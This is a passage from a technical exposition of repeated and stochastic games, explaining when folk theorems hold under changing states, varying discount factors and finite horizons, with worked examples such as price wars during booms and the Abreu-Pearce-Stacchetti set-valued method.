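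The value changes even though the player's behaviour doesn't, because a higher discount factor δ puts less weight on the good first period. Fudenberg and Yamamoto therefore cannot check incentives at one discount factor and extend the result to higher ones. Instead, they look for incentives that work at all high discount factors, with continuation payoffs within a fixed multiple of 1 − δ of the target.

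In a repeated game, the continuation payoff can't exceed the highest equilibrium payoff, because it belongs to the same set of equilibrium payoffs. The cycle also breaks this rule. At δ = 0.9, the highest payoff in the second state is 0.47, but the continuation payoff is 0.53. Hörner and colleagues note that the rule in general fails between pairs of states, which matters for computing equilibrium payoffs.

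### When the calendar is the state

The game can also change just because time passes. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, but all the payoffs shrink by a factor g each period. Players with discount factor δ then behave as if it were δg. If g = 0.4, this effective discount factor stays below 0.4 however patient they are. Cooperation needs at least 1/2, so they can't sustain it.

The argument that rules out cooperation in the repeated game when δ < 1/2 carries over with δg in place of δ, even if players randomise. With payoffs measured in units of the current period's stakes, let M be the highest total payoff that any equilibrium gives the two players from any date on. To make up for the cost, a player who cooperates today with probability c must have an expected continuation payoff of at least c. The two players' probabilities therefore add up to at most δgM. Today's expected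 payoffs have the same sum, because each cooperative move adds 1 to the total. The continuation adds at most another δgM, so M ≤ 2δgM. If δg < 1/2, this forces M = 0, and nobody ever cooperates.

Multiplying by the usual factor 1 − δ would shrink every payoff in this game to 0 as δ approaches 1. With 1 − δg instead, the feasible payoffs fill the same four-sided figure as in the repeated game, but the only equilibrium payoff is still (0, 0). If the stakes shrink more slowly, with g = 0.6, the players can cooperate when δ is at least 5/6.

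This is a stochastic game whose state is the date. Each state occurs only once, so the players cannot make up tomorrow for what they did at today's stakes. A version with only two states gives the same result. The stakes stay constant, but after each period there is a 0.6 probability that the game moves to an absorbing state where payoffs are 0. Expected payoffs in the next period again count 0.4δ as much as today's.

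In an example by Benoît and Krishna, the discount factor itself falls over time, but only to 1/2. The factor applied to period t is

δₜ = 1/2 + γᵗ/2,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the discount factor for any given period approaches 1, so the players become very patient in one sense. The game is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 5 and −3, in which a cooperative move costs 3 and gives the other player 5. Cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 3/5. At γ = 0.99 the factor stays above 3/5 for 160 periods, but the players know that they will defect from about then on, and the reasoning of the ten-period game leads them to defect from the start. The only equilibrium payoff is (0, 0) for every γ.

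If the lone defector's payoff is 4 instead of 5, the result reverses. Defecting against a cooperator now gains 2, but permanent future cooperation is always worth more than 2(1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2, because the discount factor stays above 1/2. The players can therefore deter defection at every date, and when γ is close enough to 1 they can reach any feasible payoff above the floor. Benoît and Krishna conclude that the time structure alone does not determine whether a game behaves like a finite or an infinite one.

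Kim and Li (2022), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Time-Dependent Discounting*, give a condition for repeated games in general: the discount factors at all stages must converge to 1 uniformly, so that even the lowest of them approaches 1. The set of equilibrium payoffs then converges to the feasible and individually rational set, with perfect or public monitoring. Benoît and Krishna's sequence violates this condition because for every γ there are late periods with a factor close to 1/2. The game with shrinking stakes violates it because its effective factor never exceeds 0.4. Kim and Li also prove that a single strategy profile can sustain a given payoff as an approximate equilibrium at all sufficiently high discount factors.

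The result for perfect monitoring extends to players whose preferences are inconsistent over time, such as someone who prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, but 100 today to 110 tomorrow. The method for public monitoring may not extend to such players, because it relies on a monotonicity property that can fail.

Uniform convergence is sufficient but not always necessary, as the example with a payoff of 4 shows. Cooperation can survive even when discount factors fall to 0, if players can vary how much they cooperate. Benoît and Krishna describe a 1995 result of this kind by Bernheim and Dasgupta. With finitely many actions and a single stage-game equilibrium, the gain from cheating stays fixed while the future becomes almost worthless, so cooperation unravels. When each player chooses a quantity from a continuous range, cooperation of small size ε is worth about ε to the other player,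 while cheating on it gains only about ε². Sustaining cooperation of size ε today therefore takes cooperation of only about ε²/δₜ tomorrow, so it can shrink extremely fast without ever stopping. It survives if the discount factors fall slowly enough that the sum of ln(δₜ)/2ᵗ over all periods is finite. Factors of 1/t fall slowly enough, but factors of e^(−3ᵗ) do not.

### When the state keeps coming back

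Changes that recur do much less harm to the argument. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies firms that collude on price while demand fluctuates. The firms see current demand before they set prices, and their actions don't affect future demand. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, after which all firms price at cost forever.

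Ellison (2022), in *Dynamic Competition*, sets out the version with two equally likely levels of demand. Suppose two firms charging the monopoly price together earn 3 in a boom and 1 in a slump. A firm that undercuts in a boom gets 3 instead of its half share of 1.5, so it gains 1.5. It then loses an average of 1 in every later period, and these losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. The firms can charge the monopoly price in booms if δ ≥ 0.6. The gain from undercutting in a slump is only 0.5. If demand were constant at its average, the threshold for δ would be 0.5.

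At δ = 0.55 the firms can still collude fully in slumps, but in booms they must limit industry profit to 1.57, or undercutting would be profitable. If costs are zero and a boom triples the number of customers, each with the same linear demand, the boom price is less than a third of the slump price. At δ = 0.5 the industry earns 1 in both states, and below 0.5 the firms cannot collude at all.

The folk theorem still holds as δ approaches 1 because the largest gain from undercutting stays at 1.5 while δ/(1 − δ) grows without bound. Today's boom also doesn't affect the punishment, which depends only on average future demand. In the game with shrinking stakes, by contrast, future payoffs lose value at the same rate however patient the players are.

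Rotemberg and Saloner looked for such pricing in real industries. In the working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), they used American data from 1947 to 1981 and found that an extra percentage point of growth in national output was associated with growth in real cement prices that was 0.4 to 0.9 points lower. They did not consider this conclusive, partly because demand for cement may follow national output only loosely.

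The changing state can also be the players' patience. In Dal Bó (2007), *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, firms face a new random common discount factor every period and see it before they set prices. Two firms with a constant factor of 0.6 can always charge the monopoly price. If the factor instead varies uniformly between 0.2 and 1, with the same average, Dal Bó's formula implies that they can charge that price only when the factor is at least 0.43. At 0.2 they must give up more than half the monopoly profit, and their average profit across periods is 92% of the monopoly level. Volatility never helps the firms here, because a high factor cannot raise profits above the monopoly level, while a low one forces them below it.

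Barlo and Ürgün (2011) prove a folk theorem while allowing discount factors that can come arbitrarily close to 0. Yet in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players almost surely play the stage-game equilibrium many times in a row at some point, however high the initial discount factor.

When actions do not affect the state, such results have a simple proof. Fudenberg and Yamamoto observe that players can keep a separate history for each state, so that what they do in a boom depends only on what happened in earlier booms, and a folk theorem for each state taken alone then gives one for the whole game. This method fails once actions influence the next state, as they do in the three-state example.

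## When does the folk theorem hold if every action is seen?

Changes of state weaken the classic argument most when they are permanent or when one player alone can decide whether to undo them. If the state keeps changing and no single player can stop it, today's state matters little to patient players. Dutta proved a folk theorem for such games under perfect monitoring. The theorem concerns the long-run payoffs that players can reach and the lowest long-run payoffs they can hold each other to.

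### Feasible payoffs in the long run

If all players use Markov strategies, the state moves with fixed chances and, in the long run, play spends a definite share of the periods in each state. Write x for the strategies and μ(t | s) for the share of state t when play starts in state s. The long-run payoffs are then

Σₜ μ(t | s) r(t, x(t)).

Suppose there are two states, and in each period play leaves state 1 with probability q₁ if it is there and leaves state 2 with probability q₂ if it is there. In the long run play must leave state 1 as often as it enters it, so the share of state 1 is q₂/(q₁ + q₂).

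Take the game from Hörner and colleagues in which each player moves in only one state.

| State | Who moves | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Now suppose the action affects the next state. Play stays in the current state with probability 1/10 after L and 9/10 after R. A player who chooses R gives up 1 today so that the other gets 3, and will probably face the same choice tomorrow. If each player makes the same choice at every visit, there are four possible pairs of choices.

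| Player 1 | Player 2 | Share of state 1 | Long-run payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| R | R | 1/2 | 3/2, 3/2 |
| L | R | 1/10 | 2.8, 0.1 |
| R | L | 9/10 | 0.1, 2.8 |

In the third row, play leaves state 1 with probability 9/10 and leaves state 2 with probability 1/10, so it spends a tenth of the time in state 1. The payoffs are 0.1 × (1, 1) + 0.9 × (3, 0) = (2.8, 0.1).

These four outcomes determine all the long-run feasible payoffs. A planner who controls both players and wants to maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs faces a one-player problem, where a plan that fixes one choice for each state is always among the best in the long run. The extreme points of the feasible set therefore come from the four rows, and the players can reach everything in between by using a public coin. F(s) denotes the set of long-run feasible payoffs when play starts in state s. In this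 game it is a four-sided figure whose corners are the four payoffs in the table, whatever the starting state.

The share of time spent in each state can change the kind of game the players face in the long run. The fishery is a prisoner's dilemma in a season of plentiful stock, but not in the long run. A fleet that overfishes alone earns 2 in each season of plentiful stock, against 1 if it holds back. But the stock is then plentiful in only 2/7 of the seasons instead of 2/3, so the fleet's long-run payoff is 4/7, less than the 2/3 it would get from holding back.

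For games with more states, Hörner and colleagues use a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell. For each state t, list every way to draw one arrow out of each other state so that all the arrows lead to t, directly or through other states. Multiply the probabilities in each drawing and add the products. The share of t is proportional to this sum if play can reach every state from every other. Suppose a fish stock is high, medium or low. It falls from high to medium with probability 0.2 and from medium to low with probability 0.1, and it rises from medium to high with probability 0.3 and from low to medium with probability 0.5. The sums are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for high, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for medium and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for low, so the shares are 56%, 37% and 7%.

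At a discount factor below 1, early periods count for more, so the starting state still affects payoffs. If both players always choose R at δ = 0.99, a player earns 1.43 when play starts in that player's own state and 1.57 when it starts in the other's. Both payoffs approach 3/2 as δ approaches 1. Dutta proved that the whole set of feasible payoffs also converges to F(s) as δ approaches 1.

### The floor in the long run

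At a given δ, player i's minmax payoffs in the different states solve the equations

m_δ(s) = min over the others' actions of [max over i's actions of (1 − δ) rᵢ + δ Σₜ p(t | s, a) m_δ(t)],

where the others may randomise, and the payoff and the chances of the next state are averages over what they draw. The others have to weigh what they do to player i today against the state in which they will be punishing tomorrow. Updating a guess with the right-hand side shrinks the distance between any two guesses, as in the existence proof, so there is exactly one solution.

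The long-run minmax payoff m(s) is the limit of m_δ(s) as δ approaches 1. Bewley and Kohlberg (1976) proved that such limits exist. The equations that define m_δ(s) form a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities in δ and the unknowns, and a bounded solution of such a system cannot keep oscillating as δ approaches 1. The limit is the same if players don't discount and instead care about their average payoff over a long but finite number of periods. For two players with opposed interests, Mertens and Neyman (1981) proved that each player has strategies that remain nearly optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor, so neither needs to know exactly how patient everyone is.

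In the L/R game, each player's floor is 1 in both states and at every discount factor. A player who always chooses L gets 1 in their own state and at least 1 in the other player's state. Neither player can get more than 1 in any period if the other always chooses L.

This floor cuts off part of the four-sided figure. Along the edge from (3/2, 3/2) to (2.8, 0.1), player 2 loses 1.4 while player 1 gains 1.3. Player 2 can lose only 1/2 before reaching the floor, so player 1 gains 1/2 × 1.3/1.4 = 13/28. The corner is therefore (55/28, 1), or about (1.96, 1). The players reach it if player 2 always chooses R and player 1 chooses R with probability 9/10. The long-run payoffs that are feasible and respect the floor form a figure with corners (1, 1), (55/28, 1), (3/2, 3/2) and (1, 55/28). Hörner and colleagues find that patient players' equilibrium payoffs can fill this set even if the players see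 only the state and never each other's actions.

In the game of keeping and sending, the long-run feasible set is also the same from both states, but player 2's floor remains higher in state 2 than in state 1. The set is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 3/2), which the players reach by staying in state 1, staying in state 2 and moving back and forth, respectively.

### When the starting state stops mattering

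Irreducibility excludes this kind of trap. Roughly, it requires that every state can be reached from every other whatever a single player does, but papers define it differently. Hörner and colleagues require that play can get from any state to any other under every pure Markov profile. They note that it is enough to have some state that play can reach from everywhere, whatever Markov strategies the players use. Fudenberg and Yamamoto require that, for each player i and each pair of states, there is a path from one state to the other such that, at every step, the other players have actions that give the next state a positive probability whatever i does.

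Neither definition implies the other. Suppose a game with two states switches between them each period unless both players vote to stay. Either player can force a switch, so the game satisfies Fudenberg and Yamamoto's definition. But if both always vote to stay, the state never changes, and the definition of Hörner and colleagues fails. Conversely, suppose a game has three states. In state 1, player 1 chooses whether to go to state 2 or state 3. State 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal chances. Whichever state player 1 chooses, play eventually reaches every state, as Hörner and colleagues require. But player 1 can rule out either state 2 or state 3 as the next state, so no path out of state 1 meets Fudenberg and Yamamoto's requirement.

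Both definitions make the long-run floor independent of the starting state, and the reason is a detour. Fudenberg and Yamamoto let everyone except player i randomise evenly over all their actions. Whatever i does, play then reaches any given state within N periods with at least some fixed probability p, where N is the number of states. If it fails, the next N periods offer another chance, so the expected wait is at most N/p. Now suppose the others want to hold player i down, but play is in state s and they only have a good punishment for state t. They can randomise until play reaches t and punish from there. Hence

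m_δ(s) ≤ m_δ(t) + (1 − δ) M N/p,

where M is the gap between i's best and worst one-period payoffs. The last term goes to 0 as δ approaches 1. The same inequality holds with s and t exchanged, so the two floors have the same limit. The feasible sets merge for the same reason, since the players can take the detour together.

In the L/R game, play leaves each state with probability at least 1/10 in every period, so the expected wait is at most 10 periods and payoffs from the two states can differ by at most 30(1 − δ). At δ = 0.99 this bound is 0.3, and the actual difference when both players always choose R is 0.14. *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* studies a different limit, but its discussion of earlier work explains the result here. When the period length and transition probabilities are fixed, the discounted time between state changes shrinks to zero as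 players become patient.

A much weaker condition is enough to make the long-run feasible set independent of the starting state. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, calls a game communicative if, for every pair of states, some strategy profile leads from one to the other. In a communicative game, the long-run feasible set doesn't depend on the starting state because the players can cooperate to reach any state. The game of keeping and sending is communicative, but its floor still depends on the state because a player who wants to resist punishment will not cooperate in this way.

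A folk theorem does not require irreducibility. If we change the L/R game so that play never leaves a state after R, player 1 can keep play in state 1 forever, so the game is not irreducible under either definition. But the players can still leave any state by choosing L. The long-run feasible set from both states is the triangle with corners (1, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the floor is still 1.

In games where two players take turns, the state records whose turn it is and what the other player last chose. These games are not irreducible either, because a player who always cooperates prevents the state "this player last defected" from ever arising. But the starting state does not matter in the long run, because an action stays in the state only until the player who chose it moves again.

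### Dutta's theorem

Dutta therefore states his conditions in terms of payoffs:

- The long-run feasible set, including what players can reach with public coins, is the same set F for every starting state.
- Each player's long-run minmax payoff mᵢ is the same for every starting state.
- F has full dimension.

For any payoff v in F that gives each player i more than mᵢ, and any ε > 0, there is a threshold below 1 such that, at every higher discount factor and from every starting state, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields a payoff within ε of v.

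The L/R game meets all three conditions, and simple strategies show how patient the players have to be. Suppose player 2 always chooses R, and a public coin tells player 1 to choose R with probability r and L otherwise. If anyone disobeys, both choose L for ever. Choosing L for ever is an equilibrium, since nobody can gain by moving to R, and it gives both players exactly the floor. Player 2 is the one who may be tempted. In state 2 player 2 earns nothing and must wait for play to return to state 1, while disobeying brings 1 in every period. Player 2 obeys exactly when

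δ ≥ 10/(1 + 10r).

With r = 1, the players share the gains equally and the threshold is 10/11. With r = 0.95, the long-run payoffs are (1.77, 1.21) and the threshold is 20/21. As r falls towards 0.9, the payoffs approach the corner (55/28, 1) and the threshold approaches 1. Each payoff above the floor has its own threshold, and no single discount factor works for all of them.

The game of keeping and sending shows what goes wrong without a common floor. From state 1, player 1 can keep for ever in an equilibrium with payoff (1, 0). If player 1 ever sends, the players switch to the Markov equilibrium in which both randomise. That equilibrium exists at every δ of at least 1/2 and makes player 1 indifferent between keeping and sending, so player 1 gains nothing by deviating. But from state 2, player 2 gets at least 1 in every equilibrium. The sets of equilibrium payoffs from the two states therefore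 remain different as δ approaches 1, and no single set can describe the limit for both.

### How the proof works

Dutta builds the equilibrium strategies directly and so avoids rescaling incentives, which fails when the state changes. The construction extends Fudenberg and Maskin's three phases of target play, punishment and reward, but each phase needs a new argument because a deviation also affects the state.

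If both players of the L/R game always choose R and are very patient, being in the other player's state rather than their own is worth about 15 extra units of payoff in a single period. A player who deviates to L once gains 1 today and raises the chance of leaving their own state by 0.8, which is worth another 12. The total gain is 13, compared with 1 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The proof relies on this total staying bounded as δ approaches 1. It does because the advantage of a good state wears off as play continues, so the gain in average discounted payoff is at most a constant times 1 − δ.

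A long enough punishment can therefore outweigh the gain from deviating. Because the floor mᵢ is the same in every state, the culprit averages at most a little more than mᵢ over a long punishment, whatever state the deviation left the game in. The feasible set is also the same in every state, so players can choose a target plan that gives the culprit clearly more than mᵢ on average over every long stretch, from any state. The culprit then loses a roughly constant amount per period of punishment on average, so a fixed number T of periods is enough at every δ close to 1. If the floor were higher in some states, a culprit could escape the punishment by moving there first.

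The end of the punishment is harder to handle, because the culprit can try to influence the state in which the reward phase begins. Suppose the players of the L/R game punish by choosing L for T periods and then go back to R, whatever the culprit does in the meantime. Consider the culprit in their own state with two periods of punishment left. Play is likely to switch states after each L, so a culprit who chooses L now will probably be in the other player's state next period and back in their own when the punishment ends. Their own state is the bad one in which to resume R. A culprit who chooses R instead gives up 1 today but is much more likely to finish in the good state, and for a very patient player that higher probability is worth 9.6.

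Dutta removes the temptation by making the reward phase worth the same to the culprit from every state. Marlats, who uses this part of Dutta's proof, describes one plan for each player, which players follow over blocks of a fixed length. Player i's own plan gives i the same payoff from every starting state, more than mᵢ but less than i gets under any other player's plan. A public coin can equalise the payoffs. At δ = 0.99 in the L/R game, always choosing R is worth 1.43 to player 1 from state 1 and 1.57 from state 2. If the reward phase starts in state 2, a coin can send both players to L for ever with probability 0.25. Player 1 then expects 1.43 from either state and has no reason to steer play towards one of them.

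The culprit can then do no better than play a best response to the punishment, and the players can ignore anything else the culprit does while the punishment lasts. As in a repeated game, the punishers conform because a punisher who refuses becomes the next culprit and permanently loses the better plan.

### When players' interests coincide

Full dimension guarantees that the separate plans exist. Dutta also proves the theorem under a weaker condition, payoff asymmetry, which requires only one feasible payoff vector for each player, such that every player does worse under their own vector than under anyone else's. Hörner and colleagues point out that this version assumes that players can see the probabilities with which the others randomise, not only the actions drawn. This matters when a minmax punishment requires a punisher to randomise. If the others see the probabilities, they can penalise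 a wrong mixture directly. Otherwise they have to adjust the punisher's later payoffs so that the punisher is indifferent between the actions in the mixture.

Fudenberg and Maskin's folk theorem needs no condition on dimension for repeated games with two players. A stochastic game with two players can need one, as Lagunoff and Matsui (1997) found for coordination games in which players take turns. Suppose two players each have a standing choice of A or B. Each period one player may change their choice, and the players alternate. Both earn 2 if both choices are A, 1 if both are B, and 0 if they differ.

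Playing B for ever would be an equilibrium at any discount factor if the players chose simultaneously every period, but it is not one when patient players take turns. Let v be the lowest payoff that any equilibrium gives the mover when the other player's standing choice is A. The mover can choose A, which pays 2 now and leaves the next mover facing A, so v ≥ 2(1 − δ) + δv, which gives v = 2. If the standing choice is B, the mover can switch to A, earn 0 for one period and get 2 from then on. Every equilibrium payoff is therefore at least 2δ, which exceeds 1 when δ > 1/2. Yet the payoff of 1 from staying at B is feasible, and it is more than the 3/4 or so to which one player can hold the other by always moving away from the other's choice. Dutta's conditions on the starting state hold here, but the two players always earn the same, so any punishment hurts the punisher as much as the culprit.

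### Games with a long but finite horizon

Dutta's game goes on for ever, whereas Marlats studies games with a known last period T, in which players care about their average payoff over the T periods. The folk theorem fails in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, because players defect in the last period and therefore in every earlier one. Benoît and Krishna showed that a folk theorem holds for long finite repetitions when each player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. The players can then finish with several periods of a good equilibrium, and switch to a bad one if somebody has deviated earlier. Marlats shows with two examples that this condition, applied state by state, is neither necessary nor sufficient in a stochastic game.

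In one example, each of three states has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so each stage game has only one equilibrium.

| State | Both cooperate | One defects (defector first) | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4, 4, then fair | 5, 0, then bad | 2, 2, then good |
| Fair | 4, 4, then good | 5, 0, then fair | 1, 1, then fair |
| Bad | 4, 4, then good | 5, −3, then fair | −2, −2, then fair |

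The players can cooperate until shortly before the end, move to the good state if they are not already there, and defect for the remaining periods, which gives each player 2 per period. If someone defects earlier, both players switch to a less favourable continuation that leads to mutual defection in the fair state, which gives each player 1 per period. The difference between the states makes this punishment possible, as a second equilibrium does in a repeated game. Reserving the last three periods for this endgame is enough to deter every deviation. With T = 100, both players average at least 3.94.

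The other example has a main state with these payoffs.

| | K | G | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 4, 2.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **H** | 3, 1 | 3, 2 | 6, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 4, 2.5 |

Both (H, G) and (M, K) are equilibria of this stage game, with different payoffs for each player. But (M, K) moves play for one period to another state, where both players lose at least 5. All other choices leave the state unchanged.

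If the game never ends, the players can sustain (4, 2.5) by playing (B, D) forever and switching to (H, G) after a deviation. The row player gains 2 by deviating to H and then loses 1 in every later period, so δ ≥ 2/3 is enough. If the game has a last period, they can't sustain it. In that period the row player can get 4 if the players choose (M, K) instead of 3 if they choose (H, G), and this difference of 1 cannot deter a deviation that gains 2. In a repeated game, the players would accumulate a larger reward by playing (M, K) several times at the end. Here, they would have to visit the other state if they played it before the last period. So one period before the end, H is best for the row player whatever the column player does, and the column player replies with G. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In every equilibrium the players choose (H, G) until the last period,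 and their average payoffs approach (3, 2) as T grows.

Marlats therefore adds a condition to Dutta's three. It concerns the payoffs that subgame-perfect equilibria of the finite game approach as T grows. One of these payoffs, w, must be the same from every starting state, and for each player i there must be another that gives i less than w does from every starting state. Then for every v in F above the floor and every margin ε, there is a length T* such that every game of at least T* periods has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with payoffs within ε of v.

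The payoffs that are worse for each player make it possible to punish a deviation that comes too late for the ordinary punishment. Without the requirement that w be the same from every state, players might deviate early to influence the state in which the endgame begins, a problem that repeated games do not have. The two aims can conflict, because a longer endgame makes late punishments more effective but also makes its starting state more important relative to the punishment that comes before it. Marlats resolves this by lengthening the two phases in proportion, so that differences between starting states become negligible per period.

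The condition is hard to check, as Marlats acknowledges, because it concerns the equilibrium payoffs of long finite games, which are themselves hard to find. For one class of games with deterministic transitions, there are tests that use only the game's payoffs and transitions. One example is a game in which people invest in a public good that decays unless they keep investing, and shirking is always the one-period equilibrium. If a player who stops investing loses more next period through the decline of the good than they save today, then investing until near the end is an equilibrium outcome in long games. If instead, under every pattern of investment except everyone shirking, some player gains more by changing their own action than they lose over the next few periods through its effect on the state, everyone shirks in every period, however long the game lasts.

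## How are equilibrium payoffs computed, state by state, for a fixed discount factor?

Dutta's theorem applies to sufficiently patient players, so it does not determine what two firms with a discount factor of 0.8 can achieve. Hörner and colleagues call numerical methods critical for applications in which assuming a discount factor close to 1 is too restrictive. Most of these methods build on *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990), which works with sets of payoffs instead of strategies.

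### The method for a single state

A strategy in a repeated game specifies what to do after each of infinitely many possible histories. But a player's incentives today depend only on today's payoffs and the continuation payoff after each signal, so a list of continuation payoffs can replace the rest of the strategy.

Let W be a set of payoff vectors that the players may use as continuation payoffs. An action profile α, possibly mixed, and a continuation payoff w(y) in W for each signal y support the payoff v if

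v = (1 − δ) r(α) + δ Σ_y p(y | α) w(y)

and if, for every player i and every action aᵢ,

vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ) rᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) + δ Σ_y p(y | aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) wᵢ(y).

The operator B maps W to B(W), the set of all payoffs that some α supports with continuation payoffs from W. If the players also see a public coin before they move, B(W) includes all weighted averages of these payoffs. A set W is self-generating if W ⊆ B(W), meaning that the players can support every payoff in W with continuation payoffs from W.

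In the prisoner's dilemma with the noisy signal, the signal is good with probability 0.9 if both players cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. At δ = 0.9, the set {(0.53, 0.53), (0, 0)} is self-generating. To support 0.53 each, the players cooperate and continue with 0.53 after a good signal and 0 after a bad one. A player who defects expects only 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.44. To support 0, both defect and continue with 0 whatever the signal.

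Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set W is a PPE payoff. To prove this, take any v in W and the action profile α and continuation payoffs w(y) that support it. The players start with α, and after signal y their new target payoff is w(y). Since w(y) is also in W, it has its own supporting profile and continuation payoffs, and the players can continue this way forever. The public record determines the current target, so this is a public strategy profile.

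The profile yields v, and nobody gains by deviating. For any n, its payoff can differ from v only through periods after the first n. These have total weight δⁿ and W is bounded, so letting n grow shows that the difference is 0. The inequalities above rule out a gain from deviating once and then conforming. As in the existence proof for Markov equilibria, applying them n times and letting n grow rules out a gain from longer deviations.

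The proof fails if W is unbounded. Suppose a player has one action and earns 0 in every period. A payoff of 1 satisfies the equation above if the continuation payoff is 1/δ, which requires 1/δ² a period later, and so on. The promised payoff grows without bound, and the player never receives any of it.

The set E of all PPE payoffs is self-generating, because play after any signal in a PPE is again a PPE. Conversely, any payoff in B(E) is a PPE payoff, since the players can start with the supporting profile and, after signal y, play an equilibrium that yields w(y). Hence E = B(E). Since E also contains every bounded self-generating set, it is the largest bounded fixed point of B.

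We can also use B to compute E, by applying it repeatedly to a closed and bounded set W₀ that contains every equilibrium payoff. A larger W gives a larger B(W), because the players have more continuation payoffs to choose from, so no round can remove an equilibrium payoff. If the first round shrinks the set, every later round does too, and the sets converge to E.

In the prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring and pure actions, the set W₀ of feasible payoffs at or above the floor has corners (0, 0), (3/2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3/2). Cooperating lowers a player's payoff today by 1, and the harshest response to a defection is a continuation payoff of 0. A player therefore cooperates only if the continuation payoff from cooperating is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 1.5 at δ = 0.4.

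The payoffs in W₀ add up to at most 2, so at δ = 0.4 the players can't both have the continuation payoff of 1.5 that cooperation requires. One of them can, at a corner such as (3/2, 0). If player 1 cooperates alone and play continues with (3/2, 0), the payoffs are (0, 1.2). If both defect, their payoffs are 0.4 times their continuation payoffs. With a public coin, B(W₀) is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.2). No payoff in the triangle reaches 1.5, so nobody cooperates at any later step of the iteration, and each step shrinks the triangle by a factor of 0.4. The largest payoff a player can get falls to 0.48, then 0.19, then 0.08, and only (0, 0) remains in the limit.

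At δ = 1/2, a player needs a continuation payoff of 1 to be willing to cooperate, and (1, 1) gives both players that. The players can support the corner (1, 1) by cooperating forever. They can support (0, 3/2) if player 1 cooperates alone for one period and both cooperate from then on. B leaves the set of feasible payoffs at or above the floor unchanged, so every payoff in that set is an equilibrium payoff at δ = 1/2. For δ just below 1/2, the only equilibrium payoff is (0, 0).

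The iteration must start from a large set because B can have more than one fixed point. The set {(0, 0)} is a fixed point at every δ, so an iteration that starts there stays there even when the players could cooperate. By contrast, the rule for improving guesses in the existence proof for Markov equilibria brings any two guesses closer together, so it leads to the same answer from any start.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti also simplified the search for continuation payoffs by showing that players can use extreme points of the equilibrium set. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, these points are 0.53 and 0 if no other payoffs are available. They also showed that, under certain conditions, efficient equilibria must use extreme points after every history, and that the equilibrium set of a repeated game never shrinks as δ rises. The last result doesn't extend to stochastic games, where even the payoff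 of a player with no choices can change with δ.

### One set for each state

In a stochastic game the continuation payoff must come from the set that belongs to the next state. The candidate is now a family of sets, W(s) for each state s, and the continuation payoff w_t(y) depends on both the next state t and the signal y. A profile α supports v in state s if w_t(y) is in W(t) for every t and y,

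v = (1 − δ) r(s, α) + δ Σ_{t,y} p(t, y | s, α) w_t(y),

and, for every player i and every action aᵢ,

vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) + δ Σ_{t,y} p(t, y | s, aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) w_{t,i}(y),

where w_{t,i}(y) is player i's part of w_t(y). A deviation can now change the probabilities of the next state as well as those of the signal, so the players can use differences between the sets W(t) as incentives.

B now maps a family of sets, one for each state, to another such family. A family W is self-generating if W(s) ⊆ B(W)(s) for every state s. The proofs for a single state carry over, with the current state added to the record. If W is bounded and self-generating, then W(s) ⊆ E_δ(s) for every s. The family of sets E_δ(s) is the largest bounded fixed point of B. These sets have to be computed together because each depends on the others.

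Without a public coin, a family with a single payoff in each state is self-generating exactly when those payoffs come from a Markov equilibrium. In the fishery at δ = 0.95, the payoffs 0.72 for a plentiful stock and 0.57 for a depleted one form such a family. Nothing the fleets do matters while the stock is depleted, so each payoff from that state is 0.95 times a weighted average of payoffs from a plentiful stock (weight 0.2) and a depleted one (weight 0.8). If the players have a public coin, the full set of payoffs for the depleted state is therefore the set for the plentiful state scaled by 0.79.

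### A prisoner's dilemma with changing stakes

Suppose the stakes of the prisoner's dilemma are 1 or 2 with equal probability each period, whatever the players do. All payoffs double when the stakes are 2. The players see the stakes before they move, and they see each other's actions. After any defection, both players defect forever.

If both players always cooperate, each earns 1.5 per period on average from the next period on. Each player's payoff from cooperation is therefore (1 − δ) + 1.5δ when today's stakes are 1, and 2(1 − δ) + 1.5δ when they are 2. Let the set for each state contain two payoff pairs, (0, 0) and the pair that gives both players the cooperative payoff in that state. To support cooperation, the players continue with next period's cooperative payoff if both cooperated and with 0 otherwise. To support (0, 0), they defect.

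A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2 at stakes of 1 and 4 at stakes of 2, and then nothing. The inequalities are

- at stakes of 1: (1 − δ) + 1.5δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 2/5;
- at stakes of 2: 2(1 − δ) + 1.5δ ≥ 4(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 4/7.

The family is self-generating exactly when both hold, so δ must be at least 4/7, about 0.571. With constant stakes the threshold is 1/2.

| | Stakes of 1: cooperate | Stakes of 1: defect | Stakes of 2: cooperate | Stakes of 2: defect |
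|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| δ = 0.55 | 1.275 | 0.9 | 1.725 | 1.8 |

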